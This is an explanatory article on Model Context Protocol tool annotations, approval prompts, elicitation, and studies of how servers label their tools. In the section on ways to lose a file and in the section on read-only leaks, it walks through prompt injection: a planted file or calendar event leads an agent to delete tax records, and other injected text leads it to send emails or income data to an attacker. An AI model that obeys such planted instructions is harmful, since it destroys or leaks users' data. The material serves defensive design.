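# Tool annotations and human approval in agent protocols

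## Where can a person step in when an AI agent uses a tool?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting large language model applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and it has since become the de facto standard for linking AI agents to business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. An AI agent here is a language model that an application runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the application carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action. When MCP's maintainers released the current revision of the specification on 28 July 2026, they put downloads of their main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

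Many tools only look up information, but others delete files, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, and a user who finds out afterwards may be unable to undo the action. MCP has a few features that can help the user find out beforehand. The program that offers a tool can label what the tool does and ask the user a question partway through a task, and the application can hold a call until the user confirms it. How much safety these features provide depends on who wrote the label and who can skip the question, so it helps to trace a single call and see who handles it at each step.

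### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user types "tidy up my Downloads folder" into a desktop assistant, and the assistant has access to a tool named `delete_file`.

The assistant is the **host**: the application the user works in, which holds the conversation, runs the model and draws whatever appears on the screen. For each outside program it connects to, the host creates a **client**, a component that speaks the protocol to that program and to no other. The program at the far end is the **server**. Here it is a small file server on the user's own computer, though a server can equally be a remote service. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the job of enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions belongs to the host. (Elsewhere the specification addresses many of the same duties to "clients". Since the client sits inside the host, the difference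 rarely matters.)

Before anything else happens, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema of the arguments it takes and, if the developer bothered, some annotations. The host passes the tool descriptions to the model together with the user's request. The model then produces a piece of structured text that names `delete_file` and a path. At this stage nothing has happened to the disk, because the model has no access to it. If the host goes ahead, the client sends the server a **tool call**, which in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* looks roughly like this, leaving out some routine metadata:

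```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/Downloads/draft-2019.docx" }
  }
}
```

The server deletes the file and returns a result. The host passes the result to the model, and the loop repeats. Tidying forty files may take forty such calls.

This message has no field for recording that a person approved the call, so the server receiving it cannot tell whether the user confirmed a deletion or nobody saw it. The server also cannot reliably identify a careful host by name, because hosts report their own name and version and the protocol does not verify them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) says implementations should not rely on these details for security decisions.

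The message also contains little context. By design, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context it needs. The file server receives a path but not the user's request to "tidy up". The host has that request but usually has no access to the code that will run when the call arrives. Either one therefore has only part of the relevant information when it prompts the user.

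### Where a question to the user can come from

A person can first step in after the model outputs a tool call and before the host sends it to the server. The host can show an **approval prompt**, a dialog that names the tool and the file and lets the user allow or refuse the call. If the user refuses, the call never leaves the host, so even a buggy or malicious server can't act on it. A host can also show this prompt for its built-in tools, such as a command line, which don't use MCP.

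After a call reaches the server, the server can request input from the user, which MCP calls **elicitation**. The server returns a question instead of a result, the host shows the question to the user, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. This is useful when the question depends on facts that only the server has. For example, a file server could check a folder and warn that it contains the only copy of something. In the July 2026 release post, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said the company's tools could now ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data before going ahead. But the server decides whether to use elicitation, and it can only do so if the host has declared support for it.

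A person can also step in during **sampling**, a rarer case in which a server requests a response from the host's language model. For example, the file server might use sampling to have the model judge which of two drafts is later. The host can show the user the prompt before sending it to the model, and the model's answer before returning it to the server. The maintainers deprecated sampling in July 2026, so new software should not adopt it.

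A person also decides whether to install the server, and in practice this decision may matter more than any of the others. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers observed that most clients treat installation itself as the sign of trust and draw no finer distinctions after that. The decision to install a server can then take the place of a judgement about each later call.

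**Tool annotations** are optional metadata in a tool's definition. The best known are four yes-or-no hints about whether the tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches the outside world. The server sends them with the tool list, before the model has chosen any action. Annotations do not themselves trigger a prompt, but a host may use them to decide when to show one, which the maintainers describe as their most common use. For example, a host might allow a tool marked read-only to run without a prompt but show one before running a tool marked destructive. Another host can ignore the annotations, and the protocol will still carry the call.

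### When the features arrived

Hosts and servers in use today support different revisions of the Model Context Protocol, and these features were added at different times. The first revision, of November 2024, included tools but defined each one only by a name, a description and an input schema, so a host had only free text for judging whether a tool was dangerous. The revision of 26 March 2025 added annotations, and that of 18 June 2025 added elicitation. The revision of 25 November 2025 added a URL mode for elicitation, in which the server sends the user to a web page instead of a form inside the host. Its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) also lists default values for every simple type of form field, which let a server fill in an answer in advance.

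The revision of 28 July 2026 changed how a server requests input. Until then, a server could send a request to the client over a connection that both sides held open. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the replacement, the **multi round-trip request**, in which the server may request input only in its reply to a request from the client, and the client then tries again with the answer. Every question to the user now depends on a call that the host sent. The change also removes an obstacle for Supabase. Parameshwaran wrote that Supabase had wanted elicitation for some time, but its server keeps no state between requests, which was hard to fit with the old design. Sampling, now deprecated, will keep working until at least July 2027, twelve months after its deprecation.

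### What the specification requires

MCP uses words such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY in the strict senses that Bradner (1997) defined for internet standards in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. According to the definitions reproduced in Northwestern University's *Requirement Levels*, MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD allows an implementer to do otherwise for valid reasons in particular circumstances, after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY means that something is optional. Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, later clarified that the words have these meanings only in capitals.

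The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification says that a "human in the loop" SHOULD always be present and able to refuse a tool call. That sentence has been there since November 2024, even as the features around it changed. The page also says that applications SHOULD show which tools the model can use and present confirmation prompts, and that clients SHOULD ask for confirmation on "sensitive operations" and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. It gives no test for which operations count as sensitive. It also lets developers choose any user interface, and being able to deny a call is arguably less than being asked before each one. A visible stop button might be enough if the agent works slowly enough for a person to use it in time.

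Clients MUST consider annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The protocol is less strict about whether the host asks a person, and servers MAY respond to a call by requesting more input but don't have to.

The overview in the November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* and the one drafted for July 2026 both state that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such words their defined meanings only in capitals, so the sentence lacks the defined force of "MUST". The page also states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that implementers build robust consent flows themselves.

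The concession is correct because, as the tool call above shows, an approval prompt happens entirely inside the host. No message to the server depends on it, so neither the server nor a third party watching the traffic could detect a host that skips it. One can defend the SHOULD on the same grounds, since a MUST would be hard to check and would put every unattended agent in breach. The maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely instead on sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment where it can do limited damage). Those developers would presumably call that a valid reason to depart from the recommendation. The drawback for users is that they can't tell from an application's support for MCP whether it will ever ask before deleting something.

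### Three ways to lose a file

The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, lists almost forty threats to MCP systems in twelve categories and reports that data leaks have already occurred. Labels and approval prompts are relevant to only some of these threats, which it is more useful to group by whether the error is in an honest server's label, a dishonest server's label, or the model's choice of action.

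An honest developer can mislabel a tool by accident. Suppose they write `delete_file`, copy the annotations from `list_files` and forget to change them, which leaves the new tool labeled read-only. A host that runs read-only tools without approval will then call `delete_file` without asking the user. Better documentation or an automated check could prevent this mistake. The developer may also have added an elicitation before the deletion, which would give the user a chance to stop it.

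**A malicious server** has the same false label, written on purpose. The host receives the same data as before, so it cannot tell from the label whether the error is deliberate. The maintainers warn that a server can claim to be read-only "and delete your files anyway". Elicitation gives no protection, because whoever runs the server will not program it to send the user a request. An approval prompt helps only in part, since it can show the user the tool's input but not what the tool then does.

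**The model can be misled** into calling the wrong tool or naming the wrong file, even when the server is honest and every label is accurate. One cause is **prompt injection**, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read. For example, a text file downloaded from a website might contain a line telling AI assistants to delete the user's folder of tax records as well. The model opens the file while deciding what to keep in the Downloads folder. Language models follow instructions they find in content and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, so the next call may well be `delete_file` on the tax records. The maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event, a server that reads calendars and a tool that runs code on the local machine, with each tool working as intended. Annotations are fixed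 text in a tool's definition, so they don't help the model resist such instructions. An accurate "destructive" label can still lead the host to ask the user for approval, and the user can then see that the path has nothing to do with Downloads.

That safeguard is weaker when non-destructive tools cause the harm. The maintainers give the example of `search_emails`, which is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. If the model has already read an attacker's text in the same session and can also send data out, the search may retrieve emails that the model then sends to the attacker.

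A model can also go wrong without an attacker. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation describes how a model with incomplete context infers the state it cannot see and interprets ambiguous input, sometimes sending a whole workflow down the wrong path. The article presents this as the problem that MCP was meant to address by connecting models to real systems. Access to the real folder reduces the guessing, but the model still has to interpret what the user meant by "tidy up". If it takes the phrase to mean "delete whatever looks old", it will delete files through well-formed calls to a correctly labelled tool.

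## What do the four behaviour hints say?

Whether a host asks the user before calling `delete_file` may depend on four true-or-false values, called hints, in the tool's definition. MCP's schema, a file of formal type definitions, defines what the hints mean. Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* reproduces the current wording for users of the official Python software development kit. If a server leaves out a hint, a default applies.

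- **`readOnlyHint`** (default false): true means that the tool doesn't modify its environment.
- **`destructiveHint`** (default true): true means that the tool may make destructive changes. False means that it only ever adds things.
- **`idempotentHint`** (default false): true means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the environment.
- **`openWorldHint`** (default true): true means that the tool may deal with an "open world" of outside entities, as a web search does. False means that its domain is closed, like that of a tool that stores the model's own notes.

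The destructive and idempotent hints have meaning only when `readOnlyHint` is false, since a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. These definitions have stayed the same through three revisions of the specification. In an October 2026 update to the guide *MCP Tool Annotations*, Nuri (2025) reports that the hints and their defaults are still the same. Nuri develops an MCP server for Kubernetes, which is software that manages programs across many machines.

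An honest label for `delete_file`, leaving out its description and input schema, would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_file",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

One value of each hint makes a stronger claim than the other. A developer who sets `destructiveHint` to false promises that every possible call will only add things, whereas setting it to true means only that the tool may destroy something. The reassuring values are true for read-only and idempotent, and false for destructive and open-world. Each hint defaults to the opposite value.

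### What a missing hint means

If the developer of the file server writes no annotations, a client that follows the schema assumes that `delete_file` is not read-only. The destructive hint therefore applies, and it defaults to true. The client also assumes that repeating the call is unsafe and that the tool may reach outsiders. Most of these assumptions are right for `delete_file`. But the same defaults apply to `get_current_time`, a sample tool without annotations in the Model Context Protocol specification, so the client treats it as potentially destructive and open-world even though it only returns the time.

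A developer who marks `create_record` as not read-only but sets no other hints still has a tool that counts as destructive, and needs to add `destructiveHint: false` to change that. Contradictory labels are more worrying. If careless copying leaves `delete_file` with both `readOnlyHint` and `destructiveHint` set to true, the destructive hint is meaningless under the schema and the tool counts as read-only. A cautious host could treat that pair as a mistake and ask the user anyway, though the schema doesn't call for this.

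As Nuri points out, a missing hint never makes a tool look safer to a client that follows the defaults. It only makes the client ask for approval more often than it needs to. However, when a hint is missing, the message doesn't include the default value. The Python kit represents the missing hint as `None`, which a simple if-test treats as false. A client programmed that way would take an unlabelled tool to be non-destructive, the opposite of the schema's default. The official Go kit guards against the equivalent mistake in servers by storing the destructive and open-world hints in a form that distinguishes "unset" from "false".

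Hints can also be lost by accident. According to Nuri, version 1 of the Python kit accepts `read_only_hint` in place of `readOnlyHint` without an error, but clients then see no hint. Some hosts also don't follow the defaults. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks users to review an open-world tool's result only if the server has explicitly set the open-world hint to true.

### Five tools and their labels

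The table below assumes that the files are on the user's computer and the records are in a company's private customer database. The update tool replaces fields with values given in the call, and the delete tool takes a record's ID number. A dash marks a hint that has no meaning because the tool is read-only.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent | Open-world | What a client could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
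| List files | true | – | – | false | Skip the prompt |
| Create a record | false | false | false | false | Ask, without a special warning; don't retry blindly |
| Update a record | false | true | true | false | Warn that old values will be lost; retry if the connection fails |
| Delete a record | false | true | true | false | Warn; retry if the connection fails |
| Web search | true | – | – | true | Skip the prompt; scrutinise the results |

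The last column follows the March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers, which matches each hint to at least one decision a client can make. The open-world hint, unlike the other three, matters as much after a call as before it, because it concerns what the tool's output may carry back to the model.

An update such as correcting a phone number counts as destructive, though few people would call it that, because the old number is lost and `destructiveHint: false` covers only changes that add. MCP's reference file server seems to treat updates the same way. *Request*, an issue report on its code, lists both `write_file` and `edit_file` as destructive but only `write_file` as idempotent, presumably because writing the same contents twice leaves the same file, while applying the same edit twice may not.

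Since July 2026, a client that loses its connection before the server's reply arrives must send the call again as a new request, according to Model Context Protocol's list of changes. Previously, a client using HTTP could try to resume the broken reply, so it now matters more whether a call is safe to repeat. If the server has already created a customer record, repeating `create_record` may create the same customer twice, whereas repeating an identical update or deletion normally changes nothing. The idempotent hint gives a client the information it needs to distinguish these cases, but Nuri found no client that acts on it by default.

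With three groups of tools switched on, his own server offers 23 tools, of which 15 are labelled read-only and six destructive. The other two only add to the cluster, one by starting a new program and the other by installing a package. A host that prompts for everything except read-only tools would prompt for eight of the 23, and a host that prompts only for destructive tools would prompt for six. On this server, at least, using the destructive hint as well as the read-only hint would exempt only two more tools from prompts.

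### Where four hints are too few

**The effect of a call can depend on its arguments.** A `run_sql` tool passes whatever the model writes in SQL, the standard database language, to a database. `SELECT * FROM customers` reads the customer table, and `DROP TABLE customers` deletes it. The specification's tools page includes such a tool, `execute_sql`, which takes a free-text query and has no annotations. An accurate label has to cover the worst call the tool accepts, so `run_sql` must be labelled destructive, and a host that relies on the label will warn the user about every harmless look-up.

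The usual remedy is to split the tool. Nuri recommends this for any tool that reads or writes depending on an argument, and OpenAI's *Define tools* advises developers to separate operations that differ in permissions, risk or the need for confirmation. Its example is a project manager with separate tools to list, inspect, create, update and archive projects. A separate `query_sql` tool marked read-only should also connect through a database account without write permission, because otherwise the model could still use it to run `DROP TABLE`. A tool that runs shell commands is hard to split because developers want it for commands they didn't foresee.

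Even when a tool does only one thing, its calls can have very different consequences. `delete_file` has the same label whether it deletes a temporary file or the only copy of a thesis. Clients may also cache the list of tools (for five minutes, in the specification's example), so every call in that time has the same label. The charter of MCP's Tool Annotations Interest Group leaves open whether labels set at runtime belong in the protocol.

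**A read-only tool can still leak data.** Suppose the model reads the user's tax return, then searches the web for the user's name, income and a question about deductions. The search modifies nothing, so `readOnlyHint: true` is accurate, but the search company now has the income figure. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the model fetch a web page the attacker controls, with the income figure in the page's address. The specification advises showing users a tool's inputs to prevent such leaks, but a host that skips the approval prompt for read-only tools may well skip that display too.

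To close the gap, OpenAI's *Reference* defines read-only more narrowly, so that a read-only tool must also not send data outside the conversation. But the same page gives web search as an example of a read-only action, even though a web search has to send the query somewhere. OpenAI presumably means to exclude tools whose purpose is to send data. Even so, a host can't assume from the read-only hint alone that data will stay in the conversation. It would do better to check the query whenever a tool is marked both read-only and open-world.

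Read-only tools can also expose secrets to the model. Nuri's server has one called `configuration_view` that returns the user's connection settings, including credentials. An agent that can also run shell commands could use those credentials to change the cluster, even if the server is limited to read-only tools.

**"Open world" means different things to different developers.** The maintainers concede that "external" may mean anything beyond the local machine or anything beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs. Outreach's *Tool Annotations*, the documentation for the company's MCP server, marks every tool as open-world because they all reach the company's own backend. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't count a bounded private account as open-world merely because someone else hosts it. Nuri marks his tools as open-world because the cluster is an external system, and calls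 this a judgement call. A host that scrutinises the output of open-world tools will therefore scrutinise everything from Outreach, and perhaps nothing from a similar product whose developer followed OpenAI's guide.

Agreement on the term wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a host mainly needs to know whether a stranger could have written what the tool returns. The user's Downloads folder is closed on any of these readings, but it's full of files from strangers. The same is true of a customer database that stores incoming emails, or program logs that contain text typed by an attacker. A single hint also has to cover both the text that comes in and the data that goes out, although the risks differ and a tool may pose only one.

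**No hint indicates whether the user can undo a change.** The schema divides changes into additive and destructive, which is a different distinction. Moving a file to the recycle bin is a removal the user can reverse. Sending an email only adds a message to someone's inbox, but the sender usually can't delete it from there. A developer who reads the schema literally could therefore label `send_email` and `make_payment` as non-destructive in good faith.

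Users worry about a wider class of **destructive tools**: those that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A tool in this class can carry an accurate `destructiveHint: false`. OpenAI's guidance is inconsistent as a result. *Define tools* counts a tool as destructive if its results are irreversible or hard to reverse, which includes sending an email, but refers readers to MCP's schema for the canonical definition. OpenAI's *Reference* counts a tool as destructive only if it may delete or overwrite user data, which excludes sending an email. The first test is closer to what a user would want to know before clicking "allow", but the schema lacks it.

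### What stayed out of the hints

The annotations object has a fifth property, `title`, which holds a display name such as "Delete a file". The maintainers included it because they thought it raised no question of trust, since the worst outcome would be a bad name on the screen. That seems slightly too relaxed. Under the schema, the title is one of the properties that may not describe the tool faithfully, and Basil Hosmer argued during review of the original proposal that clients should ignore even the title if it comes from an untrusted server. If an approval prompt shows "Tidy folder" instead of `delete_file`, the user has less information about what the tool does. Clients should not treat a title as evidence that a tool is safe, but a prompt is better if it also shows the tool's real name.

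Developers also proposed a task hint for slow tools that can run as a **task**, where the server immediately returns a kind of receipt and the client checks back later for the result. The maintainers decided that this concerned how a tool runs, not what it does, so the November 2025 revision made it a separate `execution` field in the tool's definition. That arrangement lasted one revision. A client had to fetch the tool list before it could know which calls might run as tasks, which Model Context Protocol's proposal for a replacement calls confusing and easy to get wrong. Since July 2026, tasks have been an optional extension, and the server decides for each call whether to create one. The behaviour hints still describe the tool as a whole.

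Anything that only one company needs can go in **`_meta`**, a general-purpose field for extra data that MCP allows on tool definitions and on many messages. Its keys consist of a name and, optionally, a prefix that keeps different companies' keys apart. According to Model Context Protocol's overview, the prefix should be a reversed web domain, and MCP reserves prefixes whose second part is `mcp` or `modelcontextprotocol`. A company that wanted to record whether its users can undo a tool's effects could write:

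```json
"_meta": { "com.example/reversible": true }
```

This works well if the same company also runs the host and can program it to read the key. OpenAI does something similar on a larger scale, with keys such as `openai/fileParams`, which identifies a tool's file inputs for ChatGPT (the prefix departs from the recommended reversed-domain style). The maintainers suggest using `_meta` to try out a new label before proposing it for the protocol. But an ordinary host won't recognize `com.example/reversible`, so it will ignore the key and rely on the four hints.

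## How many published servers label their tools, and how accurate are the labels?

A host can use the four hints only if the server sends them, which matters more as agents get tools that do more than read. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers and used a language model to sort them by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools grew from 27% to 65% of usage.

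"Usage" here means monthly downloads from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures. Someone may download a server and never use it, and a server that a company hosts itself needs no download. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out. The action share is much lower among published tools, at 36.0%. The growth comes mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer, which are as hard to sum up in one label as `run_sql`.

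### Two counts of missing labels

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the official MCP registry, a public catalogue that had 24,135 entries on 22 August 2026. The draw was limited to active servers that developers distribute through npm and that use stdio, the text channels through which programs on one computer exchange messages. Afsar launched each server once, without credentials or repairs, and requested its list of tools. Other studies of MCP servers often start from popular ones or repair broken ones until they run. Of the 400 servers, 195 started, 150 failed to start, 53 needed credentials and two had unavailable packages.

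The 195 servers offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of those had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, 41.5% of tools had none. Afsar attributes the gap to the hand-picking, since reference servers tend to have annotations. Hand-picking plausibly lowers the share, but only 16 of the 24 hand-picked servers started, which is a small sample for estimating by how much.

Of the 194 servers in the random sample with at least one tool, 72 labelled every tool and the other 122 labelled none. An earlier, unreleased run found four servers that had labelled only some of their tools. Developers seem to make one decision about labels for a whole project, perhaps when they first hear of them.

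This makes the 58.8% less reliable than a sample of 2,766 tools would suggest. The largest server has 300 tools, nearly 11% of the total, so if its author had made the opposite choice, the figure would have moved by almost 11 percentage points. The 63% share of servers without labels is more reliable. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error is about seven points either way.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, studied remote servers, which run on someone else's machine and which the host reaches over the internet. Their copy of the registry, from 27 July 2026, listed 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 had a remote address. They requested a tool list from all 9,234 without logging in, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Nearly all the others failed to connect. Of the 98,291 tools they collected, 26.0% had no annotations.

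One publisher accounts for most of the hosted servers' apparent lead in labelling, which is more than twofold. The account `io.github.pipeworx-io` runs 1,274 of the responding servers and supplies 45.0% of the tools, and it sets all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share rises to 47.2%.

| Source | Servers covered | Servers with a usable reply | Tools | Tools without annotations |
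|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afsar | Local npm packages, random draw | 195 | 2,766 | 58.8% |
| Afsar | Hand-picked | 16 | 200 | 41.5% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | Remote, all that responded | 4,838 | 98,291 | 26.0% |
| Trofimov and Novikov | Remote, without the largest publisher | 3,564 | 54,064 | 47.2% |

The gap between local packages and hosted servers is about 12 points. One plausible reason is that many hosted servers are company products whose owners want them listed in Anthropic's and OpenAI's directories, which require labels, whereas anyone can publish a package on npm without them. Neither study tests this, though, and a single 300-tool server could account for most of the gap. Both studies also omit local servers written in Python and servers that companies run internally.

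### What the labels declare

Each of the four hints can be true, false or missing, which makes 81 possible combinations. Trofimov and Novikov found 66 of them in use, but one combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools. This too is largely due to the same publisher, and without its tools the share falls to 7.3%. Those figures imply that about four in five of the publisher's tools have identical labels. The labels may well be right if most of the tools just look things up, but they reflect one publisher's template, so we can learn very little from them about how thousands of developers judge their own tools.

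Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of tools, but most of those are read-only tools, which the hint doesn't apply to. The hint applies to 12.9% of all tools, and 3.1% are labeled destructive. Both figures stay about the same when the largest publisher is excluded.

A client that follows the schema's defaults would treat unlabelled tools as destructive, along with those labelled destructive. In the full census, the unlabelled tools outnumber those labelled destructive by more than eight to one, or nearly fifteen to one if the largest publisher is excluded. If the client warns about every tool it treats as destructive, most of its warnings will therefore be about tools whose authors said nothing about the risk.

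The 3.1% figure doesn't show that authors are hiding dangerous tools, because Stein's 36.0% includes tools that only add things and comes from a different set of servers. Some destructive tools are also presumably unlabeled.

### Why authors add labels

Anthropic's connector directory lists servers for use with its Claude models. To be listed, a server must give every tool a title, plus `readOnlyHint: true` if the tool only reads or `destructiveHint: true` if it modifies or deletes data. Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading and writing, such as a catch-all `api_request` that takes the type of request as an argument. Claude can run read-only tools without the user's approval each time but always needs approval for destructive ones, so an author who wants to interrupt users less has some reason to prefer the read-only label.

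The submission portal flags tools without titles or annotations. In an older FAQ, Anthropic said missing annotations were the most common problem and caused 30% of rejections. The FAQ's example puts `readOnlyHint` next to the tool's name, but the schema puts it inside the `annotations` object. A developer who copied the example would have put the hint where clients don't read it.

One server's developer added annotations to all 11 of its tools after Anthropic's reviewers asked for them, according to the developer's *Response to Anthropic MCP Review Team Feedback* on the server catalogue Glama.

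OpenAI's *Submit plugins* requires developers to set the read-only, destructive and open-world hints on every tool and to justify the values in writing. If a server sends `readOnlyHint: false`, OpenAI tells the developer to correct the server instead of explaining that the tool is "functionally read-only". OpenAI also lists incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes a rejection notice in which OpenAI wrote that one or more annotations "do not appear to match the tool's behavior". OpenAI's review therefore checks more than whether labels exist, at least in some cases.

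Anthropic's directory policy likewise requires tool descriptions to match what the tools do. By default, though, a server only has to pass an automatic scan to be listed in the directory as a "Community" connector. Reviewers test each tool only when they consider a server for the "Verified" label. Anthropic doesn't say whether the scan compares hints with behaviour. Even a functional test could miss a false label, because a tool labelled read-only may return the right answer while also changing something.

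Anthropic's rule also doesn't clearly cover a tool such as `create_record`, which is non-destructive under the schema. Anthropic's criteria mention only tools that read and tools that "modify or delete data", so an author who is anxious to pass the review may mark it destructive. Glama's *Claude MCPB Submission Guide*, which comes from the developers of an Excel server, notes that all 22 of the server's tools are marked destructive. That could be accurate if each tool can overwrite a cell, but a host can't use the label to tell which of the 22 deserve more care.

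### Labels that nobody writes by hand

A company that turns hundreds of operations into tools is unlikely to write each label individually. StackOne, which connects agents to business software, classifies each action as a read, write, delete, search or execute operation. According to its July 2026 changelog, its software then works out the title and the read-only, destructive and open-world hints when it registers the tool.

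Generating labels automatically should result in fewer forgotten ones, and a developer can correct a bad rule in one place. But a generator can't make a distinction that its input lacks. For instance, "write" covers both creating and updating a record, and only updating counts as destructive. A generator given only "write" will either warn needlessly about creating records or fail to warn about updating them. If a developer enters the wrong effect for an action, several hints may be wrong but consistent with each other, so the label won't look suspicious.

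A generator can also start from an API definition, a machine-readable list of the requests that a web service accepts. Each request has a method, such as GET for fetching data, POST for submitting it or DELETE for removing it. The simplest rule marks GET as read-only and DELETE as destructive, but the method doesn't always match what the request does. Many services accept long search queries through POST, so a harmless search looks like a write. Some badly designed services let a GET request cancel a subscription or delete an entry. The rule then falsely labels the tool read-only, which is the more dangerous mistake. POST is particularly uninformative because a service may use it both to save a note and to pay an invoice.

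Tool names have similar problems. A test file on Glama checks that tools whose names begin with "list", "search" or "get" are marked read-only. This is a sensible way to catch forgotten labels, but if the developer later added a tool called `get_or_create_folder`, the test would require it to be marked read-only even though it can create a folder.

### Do the labels match the code?

A label can be free of contradictions and still be false. From a server's tool list, you can count the labels and look for contradictions, such as a tool labeled both read-only and destructive. Trofimov and Novikov report how often the destructive hint is irrelevant, but give no separate count of such contradictions. To check whether a label is true, you have to read the code or run the tool and see what changes. Trofimov and Novikov never called a tool, and they say they recorded what servers declare, not how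 the tools behave.

Nobody appears to have published an audit that compares all four hints with the code across a representative sample of servers. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It used source code to identify destructive tools and found that 5.4% of its tool-and-host pairings involved a destructive tool that had no server-side confirmation and was labeled read-only or non-destructive. It counts sending messages as destructive, so some of those labels may be correct under the schema. The figure also excludes harmless tools whose labels overstate their risk.

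The evidence is better for the descriptions that accompany the labels. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' code. The study's software gathers the code behind each tool, including helper functions, and asks a language model whether it matches the tool's name, inputs and description. Because models tend to go along with the way a question is framed, the software then asks the model to look for a mismatch instead. If the two answers conflict, a further step decides between them. The software found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and a small fraction of servers accounted for most of them.

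One example in the paper is a weather tool that also stores the city in the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. Its author would probably consider it read-only because it seems only to look up the weather. Errors like this in descriptions could easily carry over to hints. But the most common mismatch was a tool that did less than its description promised, so the 9.93% isn't an estimate of how many hints are wrong. If a tool claims to search local and cloud files but searches only local ones, its read-only label is still true.

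Other work suggests that developers often neglect this kind of documentation. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,831 servers and found that 3,449 gave the wrong meaning for a parameter. Those mistakes may be noticed when the model passes a bad value and the call fails, but a wrong hint doesn't make the call fail. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also notes that MCP doesn't enforce consistency between a tool's documentation and its code.

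The share of read-only labels that are false is unknown. It's also unknown whether generated labels are more accurate than handwritten ones, or how often code changes make a correct label wrong. Coding agents may already be changing the answers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so models may be writing a growing number of labels. Agents can also check labels with skills.sh's *ChatGPT App Submission*, a set of instructions that has a coding agent compare each tool's implementation with its declared hints before the developer submits the app. That is the right comparison, but the developer runs it privately on their own code.

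For many hosted servers, outside researchers can't read the code, and to test the tools safely they'd need accounts filled with sample data. Anthropic and OpenAI can check labels more easily because both can get test access from developers when they review a server, and OpenAI also receives a written reason for each label. Neither seems to have published how many labels its reviewers found false. Anthropic's 30% refers only to missing annotations, and OpenAI mentions incorrect and missing ones together, without giving a number for either.

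## Can a label written by an untrusted server carry safety weight?

Nobody knows how many read-only labels are false, so a host that skips a prompt because of one is relying on whoever wrote it. Before adding the hints, MCP's designers argued about whether a host should ever do that. Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, said during the review that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Even Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, especially those that describe what a tool does.

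The Model Context Protocol maintainers call the result a compromise. Every property became a hint, which clients MUST consider untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. A client that knows more about a server can rely more heavily on its hints. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification includes no criteria for deciding which servers are trusted, so a host can count every installed server as trusted, skip approval prompts based on any label, and still claim to comply.

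A comment in MCP's schema sets a stricter rule that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Taken literally, this would even stop a host from adding a warning when an untrusted server labels its tool destructive, though such a warning seems harmless.

### Warnings and reassurances

A host can act on a label that marks a tool as destructive without knowing anything about who wrote it. Suppose a server the user found yesterday labels `delete_file` as destructive. The host should ask the user for approval before calling the tool, because the label may be true. If it's false, the user loses a few seconds to an unnecessary prompt.

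Suppose the same server labels `delete_file` as read-only. If the host believes the label, it skips the confirmation prompt, and if the label is false, the user may lose a file. The host therefore has reason to rely on a reassuring label only to the extent that it has grounds to trust the label's author. The maintainers apply the same reasoning to proposals for new annotations. In their view, a host can't act on a read-only hint from an untrusted server, because skipping a confirmation only makes sense if the host believes the hint.

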